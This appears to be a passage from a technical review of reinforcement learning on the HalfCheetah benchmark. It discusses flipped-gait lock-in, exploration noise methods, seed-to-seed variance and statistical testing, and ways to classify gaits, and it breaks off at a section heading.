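Plappert and colleagues used a buffer of 100,000 steps, which holds 100 episodes of HalfCheetah, so an agent that spends 100 episodes in a row on its back overwrites everything it recorded before then. If the flip takes the first 20 steps of each episode, only 2 per cent of the remaining data come from before the cheetah is on its back. A batch of 128 would contain two or three of these steps on average, and they would mostly show how to begin a backflip.

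A larger replay buffer doesn't necessarily solve this. Colas and colleagues trained for two million steps with a buffer that held one million. When they used a buffer large enough to keep the whole run, performance was lower in every case.

### The price of getting up

Two worked examples show why a flipped cheetah might stay down. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose a cheetah earns 1.5 points a step on its back. It needs 20 steps, or one second, to get onto its feet, and earns nothing during that time. It then earns u points a step upright. With a discount of 0.99 and a movement that continues indefinitely, getting up pays if

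0.99²⁰ × u / (1 − 0.99) > 1.5 / (1 − 0.99)

The left side is the value of running upright after a delay of 20 steps, and the right side is 150, the value of staying down. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818, u must be greater than about 1.83. If the cheetah also used full torque for all 20 steps, the threshold would rise to about 1.97.

A good runner can easily reach either threshold, but an agent that has never practised running may stand up, stumble and fall back down. Even if it returns to its old gait at once, the 20 lost steps reduce the discounted value from 150 to about 123. Until it can run upright well enough to earn 1.83 a step, it will correctly learn from experience that getting up reduces this value.

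Irpan's fifth step leaves out another possibility. Each episode begins with the cheetah on its feet, so the agent doesn't have to learn to get up if it can learn not to flip. Suppose the flip also takes 20 steps without reward. Flipping at the start of an episode is then worth about 123, so staying upright is better if it earns more than about 1.23 per step. For upright speeds between the two thresholds, the cheetah does better to keep whichever posture it is already in.

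The second example is about how likely noise is to discover the movement. Suppose getting up requires 20 suitable actions in a row, and independent noise produces each one with probability 0.5. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A run of one million steps contains 50,000 non-overlapping 20-step attempts, so the expected number of successes is about 0.05. If an attempt can start at any step, the expected number is about 0.5.

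These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If each action had a 0.8 chance of being suitable, the 50,000 attempts would produce nearly 600 successes. If the movement needed only 10 suitable actions, each with a chance of 0.5, there would be about 100. Real movements also allow for some mistakes, since a weak push at one step may not ruin the next. The example therefore shows only that action noise becomes much less effective when a movement needs many coordinated actions, not that it is hopeless on HalfCheetah.

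Plappert and colleagues tested this problem in a simpler setting, a row of N positions. The agent starts at the second position and can move left or right. The first position gives a reward of 0.001 and the last gives 1, so the agent must keep moving right to find the large reward. They used DQN, an algorithm for tasks with a fixed list of actions, and trained three seeds for each length. Exploring through occasional random actions failed completely once the row was moderately long. Parameter noise worked on much longer rows.

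Parameter noise changes the policy's weights only once per episode, so a HalfCheetah run of one million steps tries only 1,000 altered policies. But each one behaves consistently, so it can carry out a long movement without needing a lucky random action at every step. If one altered policy in 200 kept the cheetah on its feet, a run would include about five upright episodes, each with up to 1,000 steps of data.

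### Plappert's comparison of exploration noise

The HalfCheetah experiment in Plappert and colleagues' paper compared four ways of exploring with DDPG:

- no noise at all;
- independent noise, with a new random number added to each motor command at every step;
- correlated noise, which drifts gradually, so that a random push in one direction tends to last for several steps;
- parameter noise.

Both kinds of action noise had a scale of 0.2, on commands that run from −1 to 1. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the parameter noise until it changed the commands by a similar amount. They measured the difference between the normal policy π and the altered policy π̃ as

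d = √( ⅙ Σⱼ E[(π(s)ⱼ − π̃(s)ⱼ)²] )

where j runs over the six commands and the average is over states from the replay buffer. When d was below 0.2, they increased the noise in the weights by 1 per cent; otherwise they reduced it by the same factor. The altered policy collected the data, and the algorithm trained the unaltered one.

Only the agents with parameter noise escaped the flipped gait, and they earned significantly higher returns than the rest. They had started out in much the same way as the others, so the noise must have helped them recover from the early flip rather than avoid it.

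The researchers matched the size of the noise, so parameter noise probably did better because it was consistent. Correlated noise also lasts longer than a single step, but it pushes the motors in the same direction whatever the cheetah is doing. A runner has to bend and straighten each leg at the right moments, and parameter noise can change that timing because the altered commands depend on the cheetah's position and speed.

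The match was only approximate, and the researchers measured it on states in the buffer, which for a flipped agent are mostly states on its back. The altered weights might have changed the commands by much more than 0.2 in postures the agent rarely visited, and some of the benefit may have come from those larger changes.

All four settings used layer normalisation, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the result may not carry over to networks without it. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer of the network, so the same amount of noise can suit every layer, even if some are more sensitive than others. Plappert and colleagues found it useful with and without parameter noise, but especially important with parameter noise.

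The paper specifies five seeds for a separate set of tasks with rare rewards but does not give the number of seeds for this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that parameter noise can get agents off their backs, but not how reliably.

HalfCheetah was also unusual among the Gym robots that Plappert and colleagues tested. On most of the others, parameter noise did about as well as action noise, and even agents with no noise learned good policies. The researchers concluded that those tasks need little exploration because their rewards guide the agent well.

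### Later changes to the noise

Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, tried to make parameter noise more selective. Their program looks at the last ten episodes and favours changes to the weights that earned high returns. When the returns are all similar, it goes back to exploring equally in every direction, on the reasoning that the policy may be stuck. It sets the balance with

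α = exp(−10 × (J_max − J_min) / J_max)

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest of the ten returns, provided J_max is positive. An α near 1 means exploring in all directions, and an α near 0 means following directions that have paid off.

A flipped agent with a steady gait would trigger the broader search. If its returns ranged only from 1,650 to 1,700, α would be about 0.75. If they ranged from 1,000 to 1,700, α would be about 0.02, and the program would concentrate on whatever had produced the better episodes, which might just be a faster way for the agent to move on its back.

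Karino and colleagues acknowledge that their method can get trapped in local optima for this reason. They tested it with ten seeds on a version of HalfCheetah that gives a reward only after the robot has travelled five metres, and their method did better overall than Plappert and colleagues' method. On tasks with frequent rewards, the two methods performed about equally well. They stopped training early for lack of time, so the results don't show whether the broader search eventually frees an agent stuck in a local optimum. They don't report the agents' gaits.

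A more recent approach uses a language model to set the noise. In *LLM-Explorer*, Hao, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of the task, a sample of 100 actions from the last episode and the total reward. A second model then output a constant for each motor command, which the program added to the usual random noise in the next episode. They tested this with DDPG on five MuJoCo robot tasks, with three seeds each, and it improved results on most of the tasks in their study.

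The design is poorly suited to detecting a flipped cheetah because the language model receives the actions and the score but not the robot's positions. It would have to infer that the cheetah was upside down. Hao and colleagues also chose tasks on which ordinary DDPG already learned steadily and earned good rewards, so their results provide little evidence about agents that have settled into a poor gait.

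### Exploring first and learning later

Colas and colleagues separated exploration from learning. Their method, GEP-PG, first collects varied behaviour without trying to earn reward, then uses that data to train DDPG.

On HalfCheetah, the first phase lasted 500 episodes. The program started with 50 random policies, each a simple formula with 72 weights that turned joint angles and speeds into motor commands. For each policy, it recorded the cheetah's average speed and the lowest height its head reached. In each of the remaining 450 episodes, it picked a random combination of speed and head height as a goal, found the stored policy that had come closest, changed that policy's weights slightly and tried the result.

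Head height is a better measure of posture than anything in the reward. Because the program aimed for many different combinations, it kept trying behaviours that a reward-seeking agent would have dropped.

DDPG then started with a new, untrained policy and a replay buffer full of these episodes. Colas and colleagues ran 20 seeds for each setting, after checking that two groups of 20 seeds from the same algorithm rarely differed by chance. The table gives the average return at the end of training and the standard deviation across seeds.

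| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, action noise | 3,596 | 1,102 |
| DDPG, parameter noise | 4,961 | 1,288 |
| Exploration first, then DDPG with action noise | 4,521 | 738 |
| Exploration first, then DDPG with parameter noise | 5,740 | 573 |
| Exploration only | 2,105 | 881 |

Starting with exploration raised the average score by 924 points with action noise (95 per cent confidence interval 334 to 1,503) and by 780 points with parameter noise (143 to 1,378). It also reduced the spread between seeds, by more than half with parameter noise.

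The experiment also supports Plappert and colleagues' ranking. Without the exploration phase, parameter noise beat action noise by 1,364 points (641 to 2,120). By the end, there was no statistically clear difference between using no noise, constant action noise, or action noise that started stronger and faded away. The constant noise had a scale of 0.3 and the fading noise started at 0.6, both above the 0.2 that Plappert and colleagues used, so increasing the action noise doesn't seem to help.

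Without a record of gaits, these results can't show whether flipped cheetahs account for the lower averages. Colas and colleagues suggested that strong action noise might also do badly by making the cheetah fall more often. They thought early discoveries matter less on HalfCheetah than on some other tasks, because it offers reward at every step.

They compared it with Continuous Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The car gets 100 points for reaching the flag and loses points for effort until then. An agent that hasn't found the flag therefore learns to stop accelerating, much like a cheetah that learns to stand still. In 1,000 trials of each method, the exploration program, which ignores reward, first reached the flag after about 3,900 steps on average. DDPG reached it within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of trials with action noise and 42 per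 cent with parameter noise.

The flag result is much clearer evidence of lock-in than anything reported for HalfCheetah. An agent that acts mostly at random finds the flag quickly, and learning from the early rewards makes it less likely to do so. A cheetah's early rewards are less misleading, since moving forward on its back does earn points, but they can still lead the agent away from a better gait.

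### How long the influence of early data lasts

If early data can fix a gait, changing only the first part of training should change the final result. Colas and colleagues tested this by filling DDPG's replay buffer in different ways before learning began. For 500 episodes, they used an untrained policy with either action noise or parameter noise, random policies, or their own exploration method. DDPG then learned as usual, with parameter noise.

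Runs that began with data from the exploration program finished with higher returns than runs that began with any other kind of data. Parameter noise and random policies, which both vary the policy's weights, did no worse than ordinary DDPG, and their returns varied less between runs. The content of the early data therefore mattered, not just the delay before learning started.

The advantage was also still present at two million steps, after the exploration data was gone. The buffer kept only the most recent one million steps, so DDPG had overwritten the last of the 500 exploration episodes by about 1.5 million. After that, the early episodes could only have affected training through the policy and critic they had helped train and the data that policy later collected. Lock-in should work this way, although here it preserved a good start rather than a bad one.

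Colas and colleagues also found that final returns were higher when the exploration phase had found a better policy and when it had filled the buffer with more varied episodes. These are correlations across runs, and a phase that found good policies probably also produced varied episodes, so they don't show how much each factor mattered. Performance differed little between 100 and 2,000 exploration episodes, but was worse with fewer than 100.

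Duan and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in relative entropy policy search, whose final results depended heavily on how well the initial policy performed. The algorithm did badly on average but could match the others from certain starting conditions.

Irpan suggested that, in general, this sensitivity arises because an agent that happens to find good examples early improves faster and so collects more of them, while one that doesn't predicts with increasing confidence that any change will fail. The HalfCheetah experiments support the first half of this explanation better than the second. Better early data led to higher final returns, but the experiments didn't record posture, so they can't show whether those data kept cheetahs off their backs or only helped upright ones run faster.

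## How much HalfCheetah results vary between seeds

HalfCheetah runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores, as expected if chance events early in training can fix a gait. Researchers have compared between 3 and 192 runs per algorithm, and the spread in scores depends heavily on the algorithm and on whose code they used.

### Ten runs split into two groups

The best-known result comes from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), in which Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues tuned TRPO's settings, then trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the best ones, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of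 a gap at least that large if the groups don't really differ, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The groups didn't really differ here, because all ten runs used the same settings. The same procedure on Hopper gave p = 0.18.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes the same design and gives the same t and p values to four decimal places. The two papers share their lead authors, so they almost certainly report the same experiment, not a replication.

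One split can't show how often such false alarms happen. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits should come out significant in a sound test with a threshold of 0.05. The most extreme split puts the best five runs in one group and the worst five in the other. If the ten scores are spaced like typical draws from a bell curve, that split gives a t of about 4.2 and a p of about 0.003, not far from the published p-value. A random split would produce it only once in 126 attempts, but neither paper reports how many splits the researchers tried. Islam and colleagues wanted to know whether such a difference was possible, and a search through many splits would also answer that.

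The two published numbers are also inconsistent with a single test. With five runs in each group, a t of −9.09 should give a p of about 0.00002. Islam and colleagues explain in a footnote that they averaged the t-test over the whole of training. If they ran a separate test at each point of the learning curve and averaged the results, the average t and p don't have their usual meaning. If they pooled the points instead, the test treated them as independent. But a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next, so thousands of points from ten runs provide little more evidence than ten observations.

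The experiment shows that two five-run averages from the same algorithm can differ enough to look like results from two different algorithms. Islam and colleagues also found published code that searches for the best seed, which would let a researcher present a lucky run as evidence of a better method.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each. They gave each run a single score based on its last 100 test episodes, which avoids the problem with learning curves. The t-test gave p = 0.031, and a second method put the difference at between 259 and 1,564 points. Either result would have suggested that one algorithm was better, although their true performance was the same.

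### Spread within each algorithm

Henderson and colleagues also measured how precisely five runs estimate an algorithm's average score. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed scores and records how much the average changes. The table gives the results for HalfCheetah. ACKTR is an actor-critic method that, like TRPO, limits the size of each update.

| Algorithm | Average return | 95% interval | Width of interval relative to average |
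|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 3,664 to 6,574 | 58% |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,288 to 5,131 | 73% |
| PPO | 3,043 | 1,920 to 4,165 | 74% |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 999 to 1,464 | 37% |

The true intervals are probably wider, because the bootstrap is unreliable with so few runs. Even so, TRPO's low score looks fairly repeatable, while another five PPO runs could plausibly have averaged 1,000 points higher or lower.

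The choice of code can affect results more than the seed does. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size and settings, and the average HalfCheetah returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

### Larger samples

In the *GEP-PG* paper, Colas and colleagues criticised the habit of using five seeds and checked whether 20 would be enough. They trained 40 DDPG agents with action noise, picked two groups of 20 at random, and tested for a difference. They repeated this 1,000 times, with two statistical tests and two ways of scoring a run. On HalfCheetah, no comparison was significant. The highest rate of significant differences, 5.1 per cent, was on Continuous Mountain Car.

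Zero false alarms is suspiciously low. If the two groups share no runs, a sound test with a threshold of 0.05 should produce about 50 false alarms in 1,000 comparisons, regardless of group size. Overlap between the groups could explain the result. If the researchers drew each group separately from the same 40 runs, two groups would have about ten runs in common, which would cut the false alarms to well under 1 per cent. The paper doesn't specify how they drew the groups.

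Running more seeds also helps, because it shrinks the differences that chance produces between averages. The standard deviation across these DDPG runs was about 1,100 points, so the difference between two averages of five runs each has a standard deviation of about 700 points. With 20 runs in each group, that falls to about 350. A chance difference of 1,000 points would not be unusual with five runs per group, but it would be rare with 20.

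Colas and colleagues also scored each run by the best policy it found at any time during training. On HalfCheetah, this score closely tracked the final one. Most runs that finished with low scores had never scored high, so they hadn't found a fast gait and then lost it.

The largest sample comes from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), for which Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer trained 192 SAC agents and 192 TD3 agents on HalfCheetah for two million steps each. SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher, which most researchers would consider a large effect. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen TD3 run would still beat a randomly chosen SAC run about one time in four.

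### A hundred seeds of random search

HalfCheetah results look much steadier across seeds in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018). Mania and colleagues used random search to train a policy with no hidden layers, which multiplies the 17 observations by a table of 102 weights to get the six motor commands. Because this takes little computing power, they could train 100 agents on each of six robots, with settings they had tuned on three other seeds.

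HalfCheetah was the least sensitive of the six robots to the choice of seed. The method succeeded on about 70 per cent or more of seeds for every robot except Walker2d, where it succeeded on 20 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the TRPO and DDPG results, because the algorithm is different. Random search runs each altered policy for a whole episode, as parameter noise does, and has no critic that could overestimate the value of a poor gait. It was also slower to reach high speeds, with a HalfCheetah return of about 5,000 after ten million steps, compared with roughly 11,500 for SAC. The possible spread between runs is smaller when all of them stay well below the speed of the fastest known gaits.

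Low scores in this study had two causes. With some seeds the agent needed more training and eventually did well, while with others it settled into a local optimum. The score at the end of training doesn't show which of these happened. On Humanoid, the slower seeds produced several distinct gaits.

Mania and colleagues also point out that SAC's inventors tested its sensitivity to seeds only on HalfCheetah. If other algorithms also vary least on this task, that test would have made SAC look more dependable than it is.

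### Runs that fail altogether

An average can also hide runs that barely learn. Irpan illustrates this with a graph from *Variational Information Maximizing Exploration* (VIME), a 2016 paper by Houthooft and colleagues. The graph plots the median reward of TRPO on HalfCheetah across ten seeds, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The bottom of the band is close to zero, so Irpan concludes that about 25 per cent of the runs failed because of the seed alone.

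That figure doesn't apply to the standard task, because the VIME experiment used a sparser reward, and with a sparse reward an agent can explore for a long time without receiving any. The sample is also small, since a quarter of ten runs is only two or three. If three out of ten fail, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 7 to 65 per cent.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) examines failed runs in more detail. The researchers trained a relative of DDPG that learns from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: a walking robot, a hopping robot, a finger that turns an object, an arm that reaches for a target, and a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright. They didn't test HalfCheetah. They chose these five tasks because the scores varied the most, so the failure rates are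 probably higher than usual.

On the walking task, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500 either. The other runs finished close together, so nearly all the variation came from the failed runs. The average score over all 40 seeds was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. These figures would be the same if 24 per cent of runs had scored about 140 and the rest had scored 964. After Bjorck and colleagues modified the agent, mainly to stop its motor commands from getting stuck near their limits, the average rose to 964 and the standard deviation fell to 6.

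Bjorck and colleagues also tested whether a run's starting conditions determine its score. For each task they created ten combinations of initial weights and first random experience, and trained two agents from each. The scores of the two agents in a pair were almost uncorrelated. If the same holds for HalfCheetah, the initial weights and first random movements don't determine the gait by themselves, and any lock-in must depend on what happens after learning starts.

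The study's only cheetah task was part of a wider test of 16 further tasks, each run with ten seeds. The modified agent did worse than the original on the cheetah task, so a change that removes failures on one robot may not help another.

HalfCheetah does show a similar pattern in *OffCon³* (2021), which compares two implementations of SAC with five seeds each. The paper's own implementation returned 16,784 ± 292, and the SAC authors' implementation returned 12,219 ± 4,899. If the second number in each pair is a standard deviation, the larger spread could come from four runs near 14,400 and one near 3,500, or from three near 15,800 and two near 6,900. The summary figures are not enough to tell which. Either way, the spread was about 17 times as large with the SAC authors' implementation, although the algorithm and robot were the same, so seed sensitivity isn't a fixed property of HalfCheetah.

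### What a mixture of gaits would do to the average

Suppose that a quarter of runs end with a flipped gait and a return of 1,500, and the rest run upright and earn 6,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The true average is

0.25 × 1,500 + 0.75 × 6,000 = 4,875

and the standard deviation is about 1,950. No run scores anywhere near 4,875. A reader who sees "4,875 ± 1,950" might picture a cheetah that runs at about five metres per second, but no such cheetah exists.

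A researcher who trains five agents would get one of these results:

| Flipped runs among the five | Probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 6,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 5,100 |
| 2 | 26% | 4,200 |
| 3 | 9% | 3,300 |
| 4 or 5 | 2% | 2,400 or 1,500 |

The first row is 0.75⁵, the chance that all five runs are upright, so almost a quarter of researchers would see no flipped cheetah and no variation at all. If two teams each trained five agents with identical code, there would be a 71 per cent chance that their averages differed by at least 900 points. The teams might reasonably suspect that their settings differed, when the actual cause was that they had drawn different numbers of flipped runs.

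The mixture is even harder to see from the median, which stays at 6,000 unless at least three of the five cheetahs flip. That happens about 10 per cent of the time.

### Why scores can't identify gaits

The individual scores would show the mixture above as two clusters, but they wouldn't show what the cheetahs were doing. A run that scores 1,500 might have produced a cheetah on its back, an upright one that keeps stumbling, or one that was still improving when training stopped. A single cluster can also contain different gaits, because flipped and upright cheetahs that move at the same speed get similar scores.

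Henderson and colleagues found a clear example in Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a simulated fluid. An agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without swimming. Its learning curve rises and levels off like that of an agent that has learned to swim. The researchers discovered the difference by watching videos, and urged others to show what their policies do as well as the returns they get.

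If a quarter of HalfCheetah runs end up flipped, a video of one randomly chosen run will show an upright cheetah three times out of four, and a video of the best run will almost always show one. One video per algorithm is therefore not enough. Reports need to include videos, or at least pitch readings, for every run that contributes to the average.

### How many seeds to use

The right number depends on what the researcher wants to learn. To compare two averages, the usual formula for the number of runs per algorithm is

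n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 15.7 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a threshold of 0.05. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning as a late stage of training for AI models, not for robots, uses this calculation to show how quickly the cost grows. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain about 99.

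For DDPG on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation is about 1,100, the formula gives 5 seeds to detect a difference of 2,000 points, 19 or 20 to detect 1,000, and about 76 to detect 500. In the mixture example, where the standard deviation is 1,950, detecting a difference of 1,000 points would take about 60 seeds.

Published advice mostly falls in the lower part of this range. Islam and colleagues recommended more than five runs. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a number, but suggested that researchers raise all their scores by, say, 25 per cent and check how often a test would detect the increase. Colas and colleagues estimated from 192 runs per algorithm that telling SAC from TD3 takes 10 to 15 seeds when comparing averages and 15 to 20 when comparing medians. The formula gives about 18 for the averages, so 20 seems a safer choice than 10.

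Colas and colleagues also tested the statistical methods. The bootstrap gave so many false positives in small samples that they advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs, which rules it out for most HalfCheetah papers. Permutation tests, which shuffle the runs between groups, need at least ten runs. Rank-based tests gave false positives more than 10 per cent of the time, however many runs there were, when the scores formed two clusters and one algorithm varied more than the other. Flipped gaits could easily produce scores like these, so rank-based tests aren't a safe alternative. When two algorithms' scores vary by different amounts, they recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variance.

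Readers also need to check what an error bar represents. With five runs, a standard error is less than half the standard deviation, and papers print both after a ± sign. Other papers shade the area between the best and worst runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated a SAC experiment with 30 runs instead of five and found a lower average and a wider shaded area. The lower average is informative, but the area widened partly because there were more runs. The gap between the best and worst of 30 draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.8 times the gap for five.

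Recent HalfCheetah studies don't follow a common standard. *Advanced Policies* (2020), since revised to include newer results, cites a 2023 comparison with ten seeds in which TD3 scored 10,574 ± 897 and SAC 10,484 ± 659 after one million steps. Ten seeds are far too few to tell whether that 90-point gap reflects a real difference. The paper's own methods scored between 5,748 and 6,492 after 200,000 steps on version 5 of the task, with spreads of 847 to 1,202.

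*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) trained 11 SAC agents and 10 PPO agents on version 4 to test a way of detecting disturbances. It left five of the 21 out of its detection analyses because the finished policies' returns were too unstable to provide a baseline. Excluding them makes sense for calibrating a detector, but it would distort a count of gaits, because an unusual gait may be what makes a policy's returns unstable.

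Finding out whether a rare gait exists takes a different calculation. If a share f of runs ends in that gait, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs:

| Share of runs with the gait | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Mania and colleagues' 100 seeds probably included any gait that appears in at least 3 per cent of runs. These figures assume that someone checks the gait in every run. Without those checks, even 192 runs give only a precise distribution of scores.

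## Which gaits separate runs find

Training many HalfCheetah agents with the same settings but different seeds, and recording how each finished policy moves, would show whether a new seed gives a new gait. Nobody seems to have published this simple experiment. The closest evidence is a remark about a different robot and a small comparison on the cheetah itself, and the two conflict.

### Telling gaits apart

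A gait mode is one of several qualitatively different ways of moving that training can converge to. Two runs in the same mode can still differ in speed or stride length, so a researcher has to decide which differences distinguish one mode from another before counting the modes.

Torso pitch separates the most obvious gaits. The cosine of the pitch, averaged over the second half of an episode, shows whether the cheetah ran upright or on its back. An average near 0 could mean that the cheetah stands on its nose or that it cartwheels continually, and the number of full turns tells these apart. Torso height distinguishes running from sliding on the belly, which have similar pitch.

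A cheetah's stride can be described by how often each foot touches the ground. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) used these foot-contact frequencies as its handmade description of a gait for HalfCheetah and most of its other robots. The frequencies are very different for a cheetah that hops on its hind foot and one that uses both feet. But a cheetah sliding on its belly and one sliding on its back may both keep their feet off the ground most of the time, so foot contacts work best alongside pitch. The researcher has to get the contacts from the simulator because the agent's readings don't include them.

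Joint timing can separate gaits that look the same on both counts. If the hind and front thighs swing at the same rate, the lag between them can be measured as a fraction of a stride. A lag of 0 means they swing together, and 0.5 means they alternate.

Video reveals gaits that nobody thought to measure, and reviewing it is fairly quick. Watching one full episode from each of the 384 SAC and TD3 agents that Colas and colleagues trained would take five hours and 20 minutes. However, two people may sort the same clips differently.

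Researchers can also calculate a distance between two policies without naming any gait. One way is to compare the motor commands that the policies give in the same situations. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, did this for the cheetah. The other way is to compare the situations that the policies get into. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis turn every pair of observation and action into a list of features φ(s, a), average the features over each policy's episodes, and measure the distance between the averages:

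distance(π₁, π₂) = ‖ E[φ(s, a) under π₁] − E[φ(s, a) under π₂] ‖

This suits flipped gaits well, because a cheetah on its back and one on its feet spend their episodes in different states. Comparing commands is riskier because it includes the commands the upright runner's network would output for a cheetah on its back, a position that runner may never have been in. Those commands affect the measured distance between the gaits even though they have nothing to do with how the upright cheetah runs.

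A handover test compares gaits more concretely than a distance, which doesn't show how they differ. The researcher lets one agent run for a while, then gives control of the moving robot to an agent from another training run. If the second agent continues at full speed, it can at least cope with the first agent's gait. If it stumbles, the gaits may differ, or the second agent may be unable to handle small departures from its own gait.

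On HalfCheetah, the most informative handover would put an agent that runs on its back in control of a cheetah already running upright. If the agent kept running upright, it would be able to run that way but not to reach that gait from its usual starting pose. If it turned over at once, it would either lack the skill to run upright or not use it.

### One policy with two strides

The most detailed analysis of a HalfCheetah gait covers one policy, a TD3 runner that Yasui and colleagues trained. They asked whether its movement breaks down into phases, as walking does into the time a foot spends on the ground and the time it spends in the air.

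They recorded five episodes, or 5,000 readings of the cheetah's state, and used a program to place them on a two-dimensional map with similar states close together. They then grouped neighbouring points into clusters. To choose the number of clusters K, they tried every value from 2 to 20 and calculated how uncertain the next cluster is once the current one is known:

H(K) = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i)

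p(i) is the share of readings in cluster i, and p(j | i) is the chance that a reading in cluster i is followed by one in cluster j. A low value means the clusters follow one another in a predictable order. Ten clusters gave the lowest value.

The ten clusters form two loops. In the shorter one, the cheetah is in the air with its legs spread, lands on its front leg, pulls its hind leg in, leans back and takes off again. In the longer one, it is tilted further back after take-off, lands on its hind leg or on both legs, and pushes off a second time before rejoining the first loop. Most phases last about one reading, so the short stride takes roughly 0.3 seconds and the long one 0.5 seconds.

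The loops split at the sixth phase, just after take-off. Of the 546 readings there, 276 led back to the start of the short loop and 244 led into the long one. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model to the policy's commands in each case and found that the body's pitching speed influenced the commands more before the long loop. They say the extra phases occur when the cheetah fails to return directly to the start, so the long stride may be a way of recovering its balance.

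A fair comparison of runs needs whole episodes, because a single policy can produce both a short and a long stride within one episode, and a half-second clip could show either. Someone who saw the short stride from one seed and the long stride from another might wrongly conclude that training had produced two gaits.

The same analysis could compare seeds if the researcher put the states from all the runs on one map before grouping them. If each run had its own map, phase 3 in one run would have no connection with phase 3 in another. On a shared map, runs with the same gait would pass through the same clusters in the same order, and a flipped run would probably have its own clusters. Yasui and colleagues studied only one policy, so their results don't show whether another seed would have learned the same two loops.

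### A hundred seeds on Humanoid

The clearest report of different seeds producing different gaits concerns Humanoid, a simulated person. Mania and colleagues used random search to train 100 agents on it. Some hopped on one leg, some walked backwards, and some moved in a swirling motion, though the paper doesn't say how many agents used each gait. These gaits appeared on the seeds that trained more slowly. Other researchers had already seen Humanoid learn several gaits, but Mania and colleagues argued that their larger sample gave a better idea of how common such variation is.

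The settings were the same for every seed, so this is good evidence that the seed alone can change the gait on some robots, but weak evidence about the cheetah. Humanoid moves in three dimensions, so it can swirl, or turn round on its feet and walk backwards in the rewarded direction. The cheetah can do neither, and its equivalent of walking backwards is the flipped gait, which is harder to reach.

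Gym also gives Humanoid, but not HalfCheetah, 5 points for every step until it falls, so a Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000. Random search kept finding policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. Episodes still ended when Humanoid fell, so its unusual gaits are all ways of moving without falling over, whereas HalfCheetah can fall over and carry on.

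Mania and colleagues trained 100 cheetahs the same way and describe no unusual gaits. That fits the small spread in the cheetahs' scores, though it doesn't confirm that they all ran alike.

### Restarts compared with forced novelty

Zhou and colleagues tested HalfCheetah more directly. They wanted an algorithm that finds several different solutions to one task, and compared theirs with simply retraining PPO using a new seed.

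Their algorithm, RSPO, trains policies one after another. The first is an ordinary PPO agent. For each later policy, the program checks every practice episode τ against every earlier policy πⱼ by calculating

NLL(τ, πⱼ) = −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

This number is large when the earlier policy would have been unlikely to take the same actions. The agent learns from the normal reward for running only if the episode is different enough from all the earlier policies. Otherwise, the program rewards the agent for doing things that the earlier policy wouldn't.

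Zhou and colleagues set a stricter threshold for the cheetah, at 1.1 times the average value for a policy that acts completely at random, compared with 0.9 or 1.0 times for the other robots.

To measure variety, they trained five policies with each method and calculated a similarity kᵢⱼ for every pair, which is 1 for identical policies and approaches 0 as they become more different. For policies with the same amount of random noise in their actions, it amounts to

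kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2ℓ²)

where dᵢⱼ² is the average squared difference between their motor commands, in states that either policy visits, and ℓ sets how large a difference has to be to matter. The diversity score is the determinant of the 5 × 5 table of similarities. It is 0 if any two policies are identical and close to 1 if all five are very different. The results below are averages over three repetitions.

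| Robot | PPO restarts | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.033 | 0.359 |
| Walker2d | 0.188 | 0.955 |
| Hopper | 0.418 | 0.989 |
| Humanoid | 0.965 | 0.999 |

Restarting with new seeds produced less variety on HalfCheetah than on any other robot. The difference between the restarts and RSPO is much larger than the variation between repetitions (0.013 for the restarts and 0.058 for RSPO). The ranking, with Humanoid varying most, fits what Mania and colleagues saw. But the score sums differences over the motors, and Humanoid has 17 motors to HalfCheetah's six, so part of its higher score may come from the extra motors rather than from its gaits.

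### What a score of 0.033 means

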